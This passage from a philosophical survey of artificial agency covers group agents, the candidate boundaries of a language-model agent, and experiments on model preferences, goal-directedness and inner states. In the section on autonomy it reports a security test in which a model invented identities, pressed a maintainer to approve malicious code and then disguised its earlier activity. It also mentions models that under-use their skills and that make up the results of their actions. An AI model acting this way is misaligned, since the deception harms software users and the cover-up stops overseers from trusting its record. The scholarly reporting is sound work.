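Individualists can accept this arithmetic. The verdict follows from three people's votes and a procedure that people chose, so nothing in the example requires a fourth mind. Fourie reports Manuel Velasquez's argument that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation merely carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. Velasquez thinks that beliefs and intentions literally exist only in conscious minds, although we may speak *as if* a company intended something, or the law may require us to treat it that way.

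Replying that a person's movements also originate in their parts isn't enough, because judges have reasons for voting, whereas neurons have none for firing. Velasquez's appeal to consciousness is less persuasive here, because it would also exclude Pettit's robot without showing what the robot's states fail to do. The better individualist argument is that the judges and their rule completely explain the verdict. The discursive dilemma shows that we can't infer a group's view from its members' views on the same question, but the same would be true of the output of a calculator that applied the court's rule.

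The dilemma doesn't address whether the verdict affects what the court does later. Suppose the court treats its ruling on the contract as binding when a similar case arises ten years later. By then all three judges have retired, and their successors apply the ruling even though they think it was mistaken. The ruling now works much like a belief, since it combines with new information to determine what the court does. We could still describe each judge's behaviour separately, but we would have to keep mentioning what the court had held. That seems to me a good reason to count the court as an agent in List and Pettit's sense, though not as something that has experiences.

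Pettit holds that individuals form a group agent by undertaking to reason together, but Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds it hard to see how they could take this step unless they were already an agent. Perhaps the members can take it separately. For example, each judge on a court can decide alone to accept the court's earlier rulings, and once enough of them do, the court has commitments that constrain them all.

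### The candidates in a language model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called *weights*, that training has fixed. Given some text, it produces the next word or piece of a word, adds that to the text and repeats the process. Many computers run the same weights, and each may handle many conversations at once.

Suppose an online shop uses such a model to answer customers. On Monday the assistant promises Leila a refund. On Tuesday she starts a new conversation and it refuses to give her the refund. What we count as the agent determines whether one agent has contradicted itself or two agents have disagreed.

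Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to *quasi-agents* with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, a label that leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for rejecting the most obvious candidates for the quasi-agent, the model's weights and the hardware it runs on. The weights are an abstract pattern that doesn't change during a conversation, and they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. The hardware may change from one reply to the next, with successive replies coming from New York, Texas and California, and one chip serves many users.

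Chalmers therefore identifies the agent with a *thread*, which lasts as long as the conversation, even if the company switches models halfway through. He compares a thread to an online shopping cart. According to *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, the cart is real even though it runs on hardware around the world. On this view, Leila dealt with two agents.

Jonathan Birch thinks that she was not dealing with a lasting agent. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his argument that each step is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and that only a written record connects the steps. It is as if a new doctor took over at every appointment and read the previous doctor's notes.

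Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps are connected by much more than the text. As a model reads or writes, it stores the results of its internal calculations at each word and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the 101st step can draw on 64,000 such connections. Some of them carry something like an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", an internal state representing "rabbit" appeared before it wrote the first word of the line and steered the line towards that ending.

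This is a good answer to Birch, but it also counts against Chalmers's threads. If a different model takes over after the words "His hunger", it has to process the text from scratch and may work towards "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then contains two minds in succession. If the same model instead moves to another computer, it rebuilds almost exactly the same states.

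### The actor or the part

A chatbot can answer as a helpful assistant in one conversation and as a pirate in the next. Anthropic, which develops Claude, explains that language models learn to portray characters because predicting what people write requires modelling the writer. Murray Shanahan and others developed the *role-play* account, on which we should treat a chatbot's "I want" as a character's line, which is no more evidence of what the model wants than Macbeth's lines are of what the actor wants.

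Behind Macbeth there is an actor with beliefs and desires of his own. With a language model, it is unclear whether anyone is there besides the character. Keeling and Street consider a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. We can predict a good deal by attributing beliefs and desires to the queen and the bard, but we predict better by attributing them to Roberta and Callum, so the game contains two minds, not four. They argue that a conversation with a chatbot has no such simpler explanation. The character is a real pattern, in Dennett's sense, and it exists in the exchange between user and model, so it can survive a change of model.

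They present this as plausible to anyone who accepts Dennett's approach, not as a proof. A realist will want to find states that sustain the character, and Beckmann and Butlin offer some evidence of them. They used a conversation that had gradually led a model to describe itself as conscious. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the stored results of its earlier replies, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. The experiment was small and involved only one model, but it suggests that a character depends on more than the user's imagination.

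If characters are real, we have to decide how many there are. Beckmann and Butlin describe one view on which a new mind begins whenever a conversation shifts to a different stable character. The difficulty is that the new mind starts with access to its predecessor's memories. People who knew Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head, said he was "no longer Gage", but we usually think that one man lived through the accident. On another view, a character is the same mind in every conversation where the model adopts it. Leila's Monday and Tuesday assistants are then a single mind, although neither conversation contains any information about the other. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between these views and the simpler one that each conversation has its own mind.

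Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, doubts that our ordinary idea of a self fits language models. Pausing a model for a year between two words would not change its output, but if you could pause a cook, the pan would boil over. Beckmann and Butlin report his suggestion that what a model's "I" refers to may vary with the context. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) shows that the effect of deleting a set of weights could depend on what the self is. Deletion would destroy a self that consists of those weights, shrink one that consists of a family of models, and leave one that consists of a goal unharmed, provided the goal survives elsewhere.

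### Adding memory and tools

Shanahan sets aside systems that use tools or remember earlier conversations, but these abilities make a difference. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds, for example, a long pause matters because the deadline for Leila's refund could pass before it ends.

Language models also create new ways to divide a system. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what has been set up in the software, such as stored notes and permissions, the goals and plans that currently constrain the system's behaviour, and how the system describes itself. A program might say "I never recommend speculative assets" while following a plan that recommends them. We would probably believe the statement if we took the agent to be the character the program presents, but we would look at the plan if we took it to be the whole system.

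List and Pettit's conditions give different results for each candidate. The weights may contain a lot of information about refunds in general, but nothing in them registers Leila's request, and as a file of numbers on a disk they do nothing. Monday's conversation registers the request and can perhaps be described as having a state that favours helping her, but it can only produce text. A system with access to the shop's records and payments can look up her order, send the money and try again if the payment fails, much as Pettit's robot adjusts to different bottles.

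| Candidate | Can it use on Tuesday what Leila said on Monday? | What has happened if Tuesday's answer contradicts Monday's? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | One thing has produced both answers |
| One conversation | No, Tuesday's is a new one | Two agents have disagreed |
| The character, wherever it appears | No | One mind has given conflicting answers in separate branches |
| The model with its memory and tools | Yes, if it saved a note | One agent has contradicted itself |

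The choice of boundary isn't arbitrary, since some boundaries keep together parts that share information and others separate them. If a promise the assistant makes on Monday can't affect anything on Tuesday, there is little point in criticising the assistant for inconsistency. On the self-maintenance account, an agent must also draw its own boundary, but here engineers decide what the memory contains and who can use it.

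Rovane's idea suggests also checking whether the system resolves conflicts in its own memory. Suppose the memory contains both the promise and the refusal. If the system detects the conflict, works out which answer to honour and corrects the other, it is doing what Priya and Tom do about the table they promised twice. But if both notes remain until an employee finds them, the shop is the agent that has to resolve the conflict.

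## Experiments on goals and preferences in language models

Judging whether a language model's choices are generally consistent with one another takes more evidence than one broken promise about a refund. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines far more choices, from 23 models of about the same generation as OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024).

### Fitting utilities to choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They repeatedly showed each model two outcomes, in both orders, and asked which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B".

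Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers let the utility of each outcome vary around an average. If outcome *x* has an average utility of μₓ and a variance of σₓ², the model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The researchers found the averages and variances that best fitted some of a model's choices, then checked how well they predicted the rest.

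The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The largest models had cyclic preferences in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

These results are evidence of coherence. The rankings also stayed much the same in GPT-4o and its smaller version when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options. But averaging over both orders of the options can hide a preference for whichever comes first. If a model always answers "A", it chooses each outcome half the time, and the method treats it as indifferent. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the cultural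 values that surveys find in models belong to the models or come from the survey's design, and found significant limitations in the survey method.

### One ranking or several?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) checked whether wording and order could explain the inconsistencies. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, US cities, radioactive isotopes and people a runaway car might kill. Even with the wording and order fixed, the choices were inconsistent in ways that equal amounts of random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain. For example, GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, would sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, the executive to save an old woman, and the old woman to save the athlete.

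Their test also counts milder inconsistencies. Suppose a model chooses A over B 84% of the time and B over C 63% of the time. If the noise is the same for every item, it should choose A over C at least 84% of the time. But Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between items. If the noise is much larger for C, a single set of utilities can produce those first two rates and a rate of only 75% for A over C. Some of the inconsistencies may therefore fit one ranking, though the cycle with the athlete can't.

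Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself, much as three consistent judges can produce an inconsistent majority. GPT-OSS-20B needed the equivalent of nearly four rankings for the car dilemmas, while Google's Gemma 4 needed only one. The researchers trace the rankings to the many authors and annotators whose values went into the training. But GPT-OSS-20B also needed about two rankings to compare the half-lives of isotopes, a question of fact, so some of the rankings may be different ways of guessing rather than different sets of values.

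The tenant with cyclic preferences about houses was still an agent, so a few cycles in a language model's preferences don't show that the model isn't an agent. They do make it harder to say what the model prefers.

### Preferences or familiar text?

A model's answers could be coherent without affecting what it does. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) cites two studies that also looked at behaviour. In one, several models gave up points to avoid what the instructions described as pain, depending on how intense the pain was said to be. In the other, the topics models said they preferred often predicted their choices in a virtual environment, even when those choices had a drawback.

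However, people also give things up to avoid pain, and they write about it. A model trained on their writing might make the same choices because people in such stories usually do. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call this the *extrapolation explanation*. They propose that researchers test it before drawing conclusions from an experiment, by asking models that took no part to predict how a person would respond.

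Schulz and Scheuber tested whether other models could predict the results of an earlier study of GPT-4. In that study, GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and as less anxious if it then read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the rise and the fall, and roughly how large each would be. The earlier study therefore can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of familiar text. GPT-4 may still have had such a state, because a model that did would have given the same answers. Schulz and Scheuber also reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced similar states in them. None of the studies of text-trained models included a test that ruled out continuation of familiar text as the explanation.

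### Skills that a model has but doesn't use

If a model does a task badly, it may lack the necessary skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve by using all its relevant skills:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its skills − random performance)

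In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically out by 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 measurements is out by only 0.2 cm.

In a separate task, the researchers tested how well each model could estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well. If the simulated towers average 18 cm, random towers average 15 cm and the model's real towers average 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if its real towers are as tall, on average, as its simulated ones.

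The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build something afterwards. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it took only one measurement of each before it started building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its skills allowed.

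The models ranked in much the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model and not just about tower-building. The results support the view that these models pursued the goals people gave them, though often half-heartedly. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have given the models a tendency to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that stopped measuring for this reason might be trading one goal against another. The figures come from models that are now several generations old. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the results of their own actions.

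*Under the Influence* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that received advice while carrying out a task. Advisers could sway the models towards harmful actions as well as helpful ones, yet when asked to rate the advised action before its results were known, the models reliably told the two apart. Poor choices can have other causes, such as looking only one step ahead or repeating earlier actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to estimate these tendencies together with a model's preferences, so that researchers don't mistake a short-sighted choice for an unusual preference.

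An agent also has to keep its goal over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) studied models managing a simulated investment portfolio. Their goal changed during the task, for example between making profits and reducing emissions. When this change was the only pressure on them, models that misstated their goal at the end nearly always gave a mixture of the two. The earlier goal may still have influenced them. Alternatively, a model that could still read both instructions might have combined them in its answer without pursuing both goals.

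### Changing what an action achieves

A stricter test, suggested by Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, is to change what an action leads to and see whether the agent adjusts. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, which had to navigate mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still fetched the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key.

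The model usually left the key alone when it had no use for it, as we would expect if it fetched the key to open the door. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the key still attracted the model because keys often mean progress in the games that people write about. This attraction is a little like a habit. However, the model's input showed that there was no door, whereas the rats in the 1981 experiment had to combine two things they had learned separately.

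In the Wisconsin card-sorting task, a participant sorts cards by a hidden rule, such as matching colours, and the rule changes without warning. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that a language model learned the rules efficiently, and that its mistakes more often came from sticking to an old rule than from responding at random. This shows some ability to adjust to feedback. But the task is standard in psychology, so the model may have learned from its training text that the rule changes.

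Schulz and Scheuber ran an experiment that depends less on what a model has read. They trained sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. If control had made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 65,000 experiments.

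The result is good evidence that the training was sensitive to whether actions brought rewards, a sensitivity psychologists test for in rats by giving them free food. It doesn't show that the copies believed their actions mattered. Schulz and Scheuber say the next step is to give an untrained copy a written account of the same history. If that copy also learns faster, a description alone can produce the same result.

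Schulz and Scheuber also propose, but have not run, a devaluation test like the one for rats. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer. If only the copy trained for longer kept working for the devalued reward, its behaviour would look like a habit. But plenty of text describes habits, so a model might reproduce the pattern from its training text. They would therefore also look for a pathway inside the model that links the cue to the response and, if they found one, switch it off to see whether the copy stopped.

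The psychologist Edward Tolman found another sign of goal-directed control. Rats that had explored a maze without any reward could quickly use what they had learned once there was food in it. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models from Alibaba. Models that explored without rewards and then trained with them did slightly better than models rewarded throughout, but one model ended up worse on some tests than it was at the start. Improvement after exploring also doesn't show that a model learned what its actions lead to, as a rat does when it learns the layout of a maze.

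### Reading a model's inner states

Researchers can look for goals and beliefs inside a model with a *probe*, a small program trained to read particular information from the model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify what was in each square of the maze. Before GPT-OSS-20B began to reason about its move, the best kind of probe was correct about 75% of the time. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been good moves in the maze that the probe had read.

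This is what we would expect if the model had an inaccurate map and acted sensibly on it, as someone with the wrong address for a shop may walk confidently down the wrong street. But overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded one, so some of the errors may have come from the probe rather than the model's map.

Another probe predicted the model's next moves all at once. It got the first five right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing, so the model contained some information about where it was going, but not a detailed route. Claude's early "rabbit" state is a clearer example of planning because it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

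As with the tree rings, finding the information doesn't show that the model uses it, so researchers also have to change the inner state and check whether the model's output changes. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, mention an early success with a model that predicted moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found states that tracked the pieces on the board, and when they altered these states, the model's predictions changed. This supports the claim that the states represented the board, because the model used them to predict moves.

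Arghal and colleagues had less success when they altered GPT-OSS-20B's internal representation of its own position or its goal's position in the maze. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Changing the activity in one layer, at the points where the probes had detected the map, didn't change the model's moves. The researchers could change the moves only by replacing the activity in every layer at once, either where the model processed the maze, which is much like showing it a different maze, or just before it gave its move, which is much like choosing the move for it.

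### Knowing the better move and making the worse one

Luo and colleagues looked for information about how good each available action is, which is closer to a preference. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two older models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, in small mazes and a simulated online shop. In the mazes, GPT-OSS-20B made a worse move while a probe correctly identified the best one in 37.5% of cases. The model made the best move while the probe misidentified it in only 0.1% of cases.

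The comparison is a little unfair because the probe, unlike the model, had learned from the correct answers to 1,200 mazes. But it shows that the model contained information that favoured a better move, and that this information didn't determine what the model did. In Davidson's terms, this resembles having a reason and not acting on it.

Luo and colleagues then tried to give this information more influence over the model's choices. Pushing the model's activity in the direction that the probe used to read values had little consistent effect. They had more success with a change based on how the activity naturally differs when one action is better than another. Using the probe to decide when to apply this change, they raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score in the online shop from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1. This suggests that states related to an action's value can influence what the model does, though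 normally not enough to make it choose well.

Written reasoning seems to have a stronger influence. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points while it reasoned about a move and made it choose immediately. Its choice typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text eventually announced a choice, the choice had almost always settled earlier, typically by more than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of the later reasoning may therefore not have affected the move.

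But when the researchers gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, its move tended to follow that reasoning. Editing its internal activity during the reasoning had much less effect. This is evidence that the reasons a model writes before it acts can help cause the action, whereas an explanation it writes afterwards can't. A sceptic could still say that the borrowed text works like an instruction. If the text leans towards "left", the model may go left without weighing the reasons in it.

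Berg and Kaiser avoided this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only the model's inner state. Each model wrote about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", then processed the finished text again. While it read about one zone, the researchers added a pattern of activity taken from passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, or unpleasant ones, such as dread. They stopped adding the pattern before asking the model to choose which zone to continue in.

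In five of the seven open-weight models, the pleasant pattern made the model more likely to choose that zone, and the unpleasant pattern made it less likely. Random patterns of the same strength had much smaller effects. The visible text was identical each time, so differences in the text can't explain the result. Schulz and Scheuber would still want to rule out that the pattern carried a character or attitude the model had learned from text.

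In one of the models, the effect was nearly absent before the developers trained it to give the kinds of answers people prefer. This suggests that such states came to guide the model's choices through that training. But the states may not have represented how the model itself felt. When the text described visits by someone called Maya, adding the pattern to her visits changed the model's choice about as much as adding it to the model's own visits. The pattern seems to have made the zone look better or worse to the model, regardless of who had been there.

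Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool that removed the pattern they had added. The model used it on about 35% of turns when the pattern was strongly unpleasant, compared with 4–5% when it was pleasant and about 7% when it was random. An animal that behaved like this would seem to want the unpleasant state to stop. The model's behaviour is harder to interpret because the pattern also affected what it wrote, and it could read its own words. It may have used the tool because its recent answers sounded as if something was wrong.

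## Whether artificial systems meet the criteria

Even if researchers found out exactly why OLMo-2 used its tool to remove an unpleasant state, people could still disagree about whether using the tool was an action, because they require different things of an agent. The table compares four systems on the main conditions. The game-player is DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games from the score. The system in the last column works on one task for hours, searching the web, running programs and keeping notes.

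| | Thermostat | Game-player | Language model answering one prompt | Language model working for hours with tools and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something inside it produces its output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It corrects its course as it goes | Yes | Yes | Contested | Yes |
| It has inner states that can be mistaken | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| It learned to act for the sake of later effects | No | Yes | Depends on its training | Depends on its training |
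| Beliefs and desires produce what it does, and ought to fit together | No | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| It keeps to plans | No | No | Contested | Contested |
| It reflects on its reasons | No | No | Contested | Contested |
| It keeps itself in existence | No | No | No | No |

A model answering one prompt uses the words it has already written to produce the next, so it can detect a mistake in its reasoning and change its approach. But it gets no outside feedback until the answer is complete. A model with tools can run a program, get an error message and rewrite the program, which is more like a beetle getting back on course after meeting a stone.

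The metal strip in a thermostat can misrepresent the temperature only because an engineer put it there to indicate temperature. The other systems acquired their inner states through training, which may be enough for those states to misrepresent things. Some critics, though, think a machine's states mean something only to the people who use it.

Whether a language model learned to act for later effects depends on how its developers trained it. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes the usual stages. The model first learns to predict the next word of existing text, where its guess has no effect on what comes next. In later stages it produces whole answers or chains of reasoning, and the developers reward the good ones. This can reward an early step for leading to a good conclusion, which is the kind of learning Butlin requires. But the company DeepSeek also trained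 smaller models to imitate about 800,000 chains of reasoning written by a large model. Butlin would not count a model trained only by imitation as an agent.

A model that chooses a rhyme before it starts a line has a plan of a sort, but the plan lasts only seconds. A model that works for hours can write a plan in its notes. That plan is a commitment in Bratman's sense only if it settles what the model does later, so that the model doesn't decide again at every step.

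Either model can also write that it has weighed its reasons and rejected some of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats such reports as weak evidence and notes that there is little evidence so far about how memory and tools affect a model's ability to examine its own states.

### Agency in five dimensions

A table of this kind doesn't show differences of degree. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces the question "Is it an agent?" with a profile of five dimensions. One system may score higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others, so there may be no answer to which has more agency overall.

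*Goal-directedness* is the basic dimension. A system is minimally goal-directed if we can predict or explain its behaviour better by saying that it seeks certain states. Bacteria pass this test, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking any state. A system is highly goal-directed if it has goal-directed control and not only habits. *Autonomy* begins with the ability to start behaving unprompted, and increases as a system relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without another person's help. Someone with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only with their eyes lacks efficacy but may score highly on the other dimensions.

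*Planning* requires a system to have learned to take steps that bring benefits only later, and the system scores higher the further ahead it can plan. *Intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons. In Dung's view, a system has this ability if its beliefs can combine with many different desires and it can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them. He leaves open whether a less demanding condition would be enough.

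A robot that moved entirely at random could start moving and knock things over without help, but it would not be pursuing any goal. Dung therefore holds that a system without any goal-directedness is not an agent.

Dung gave the chatbots of the time no score for autonomy or efficacy, because they waited for a prompt and produced only text, which a person then had to act on. Current agents differ in both respects. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes agents that store information in a memory and operate search engines, databases and other software. Fourie reports a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute on Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model. The model pursued the goal it was given without needing a person to carry out the steps. It looked up the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to persuade one of the maintainers to approve malicious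 code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

A person usually sets the task, but if a shopkeeper asks an agent to keep the stock records accurate all week, the agent decides when to check them and what to do about each error. List compares a system that waits for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time. A high score for autonomy is harder to justify, because the model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, and anything it learns has to go into its notes.

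Efficacy also varies among systems with the same abilities. *Agency from a causal perspective* points out that a thermostat can control only the heater, while a language model's influence depends on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of people.

Guidance matters much more in long tasks. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent that follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and still puts eggshells and salt in the mixture, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.98⁵⁰, about 36%. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the chance of finishing with none is 0.998⁵⁰, about 90%. An agent that can work reliably for hours probably corrects many of its own errors.

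### Beliefs and desires in a text file

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that most theories of belief and desire imply that some existing AI systems have both. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023. Each resident had a written backstory and a growing file of memories. A language model picked out the important memories, drew general conclusions from them and planned the resident's day. One resident, whose backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and used their answers to plan the party.

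On one theory, to want a party is to tend to act in ways that would bring one about if your beliefs were true. The resident acted this way, so on this theory it wanted a party. Davidson's and Dennett's theories imply the same, because it is hard to explain all those conversations without mentioning the party. Representationalists also require an inner item that stands for something, helps to cause behaviour and interacts with other such items roughly as we expect beliefs and desires to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find such items in the memory file, which contains English sentences about what the resident has seen and wants.

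Some theories give a different answer. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that having a belief partly consists in a tendency to have certain conscious experiences, so an unconscious system could be at most a borderline believer. Another theory defines desire by a tendency to feel pleasure. A third requires beliefs and desires to work as psychologists find they do in humans, so a very different system may not have any. On the more permissive theory based on tendencies to act, even DQN may have beliefs, although it has no model of what its moves lead to.

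The sentence about the party in the Smallville file may count as part of a desire because of what the rest of the system does with it, though a critic could say it is only an instruction. Barandiaran and Almendros compare language models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is trying to do. The notes have no desires by themselves, but if he reads one, works out what it requires and spends the day on it, we can reasonably say that the man together with his notes has a goal. We can test whether the Smallville sentence works in a similar way by deleting it, or by adding one about a flood in the party venue, and seeing whether the resident's plans change sensibly.

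Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a condition to exclude puppets. A marionette may move like someone who wants a drink, but the explanation of each movement includes the puppeteer's thoughts about that very movement. An AI agent is like the marionette if a user tells it which button to click at every step. This is not so when the user asks for a party and leaves, because no person has thought about the individual invitations before the agent sends them.

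The condition leads Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini to the awkward conclusion that Microsoft has no real beliefs or desires, because the lawyers who file a lawsuit for the company think about what they are doing on its behalf. List and Pettit would disagree, and the example of a court whose judges apply an old ruling that none of them accepts supports their view well.

### Mechanism, randomness and choice

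Critics of machine agency often object that a language model only multiplies numbers. List answers that a person likewise consists of cells, none of which has a mind. We can describe the same person in terms of neurons or in terms of what they want, and the first description doesn't make the second false. This rebuts the objection but doesn't show that any machine is an agent. To decide whether a system is one, List asks whether describing it as an agent explains it clearly better than the alternatives. He thinks this isn't so for a thermostat or for a simple chess computer, since a rule that gives one move for every position explains the computer equally well. He also notes the possible reply that we may be unable to state the rule without mentioning the computer's goal.

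List is discussing free will, which in his view requires three things:

1. **Intentional agency.** The system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
3. **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

Suppose an AI agent is deciding whether to refund a customer. The exact state of its chips, including the numbers that determine any random choices, may allow only one outcome. But if we describe the agent only by its goals and what it knows about the order, both outcomes may be possible. List argues that the second description is the one that matters for choice, because explaining what an agent did means explaining why it took one option rather than another.

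But a tossed coin also has two possible results if we ignore the exact force of the toss, and it does not choose between them. The third condition excludes the coin by requiring that the agent would give the refund only if it intended to, and that it would still do so in slightly different circumstances if it had the same intention. Researchers can test this by altering the agent's inner states or its written reasoning, and experiments so far have had mixed results.

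In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a language model's apparent choices come from a random draw. At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature*, *T*, changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.9 and "refuse" a probability of 0.1. It approves 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 99% at 0.5, and 75% at 2. The program can also skip the draw and always take the most likely word.

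Keshet is right that randomness is not choice. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, likewise observes that adding randomness to an agent only makes it less predictable. But this doesn't show that the model makes no choices, because the draw can be turned off. With or without the draw, the model is responding to a reason for a refund if it gave "approve" a probability of 0.9 but would have given it 0.1 had the parcel arrived undamaged. People's actions can also depend partly on chance. If Schurger's model is correct, random brain activity determined exactly when Libet's participants moved, but they still moved on purpose.

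Keshet adds that developers don't use sampling in training, so a model learns only to match existing text. That is true of the first stage of training, but in the later stages that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, the model learns from rewards for its own answers.

### Norms of the system's own

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set out in 2009, and conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. A model lacks individuality because people build it and keep it running, and nothing it does produces or sustains it. It is also unclear where the system begins and ends. It lacks normativity because performing badly doesn't put its existence at risk, and people chose the standard of success used in its training. It only partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry because it does nothing until it is prompted.

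In "Transforming Agency", Barandiaran and Almendros call a chatbot a "library-that-talks". They accept that tools, memory and written plans make a model more of a source of what it does. On their account, the prompt fixes the course a bare model follows, whereas a model that writes and rereads its own plans can change that course. They still call its behaviour an *operation*, a sequence that an observer can describe as serving an end, and reserve the word *action* for behaviour whose end the agent sets for itself.

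A coding agent can now run a test, find that its program fails and fix it before anyone has seen the result. The argument that a model can identify its mistakes only when someone asks is therefore out of date for many systems. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* makes the narrower claim that language models can't evaluate their outputs without relying on external signals, and the failed test is such a signal. But relying on an outside check doesn't show that the standard belongs to someone else, since a carpenter also uses a spirit level to find out whether a shelf is straight.

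However, neither the test nor the memory makes the system sustain itself, so its two main failures remain. The best reply is that an agent can pursue a goal it didn't set and doesn't need for its survival, as a courier does when delivering someone else's parcel. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the courier is already a living agent with concerns of her own. That is true, but a further argument is needed to show that nothing without such concerns can act.

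### What would it take to make a commitment?

Keshet argues that a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, while a thermometer that gives the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because its reading has meaning only for us. He thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. He also argues that a model trained only on text connects words only to other words.

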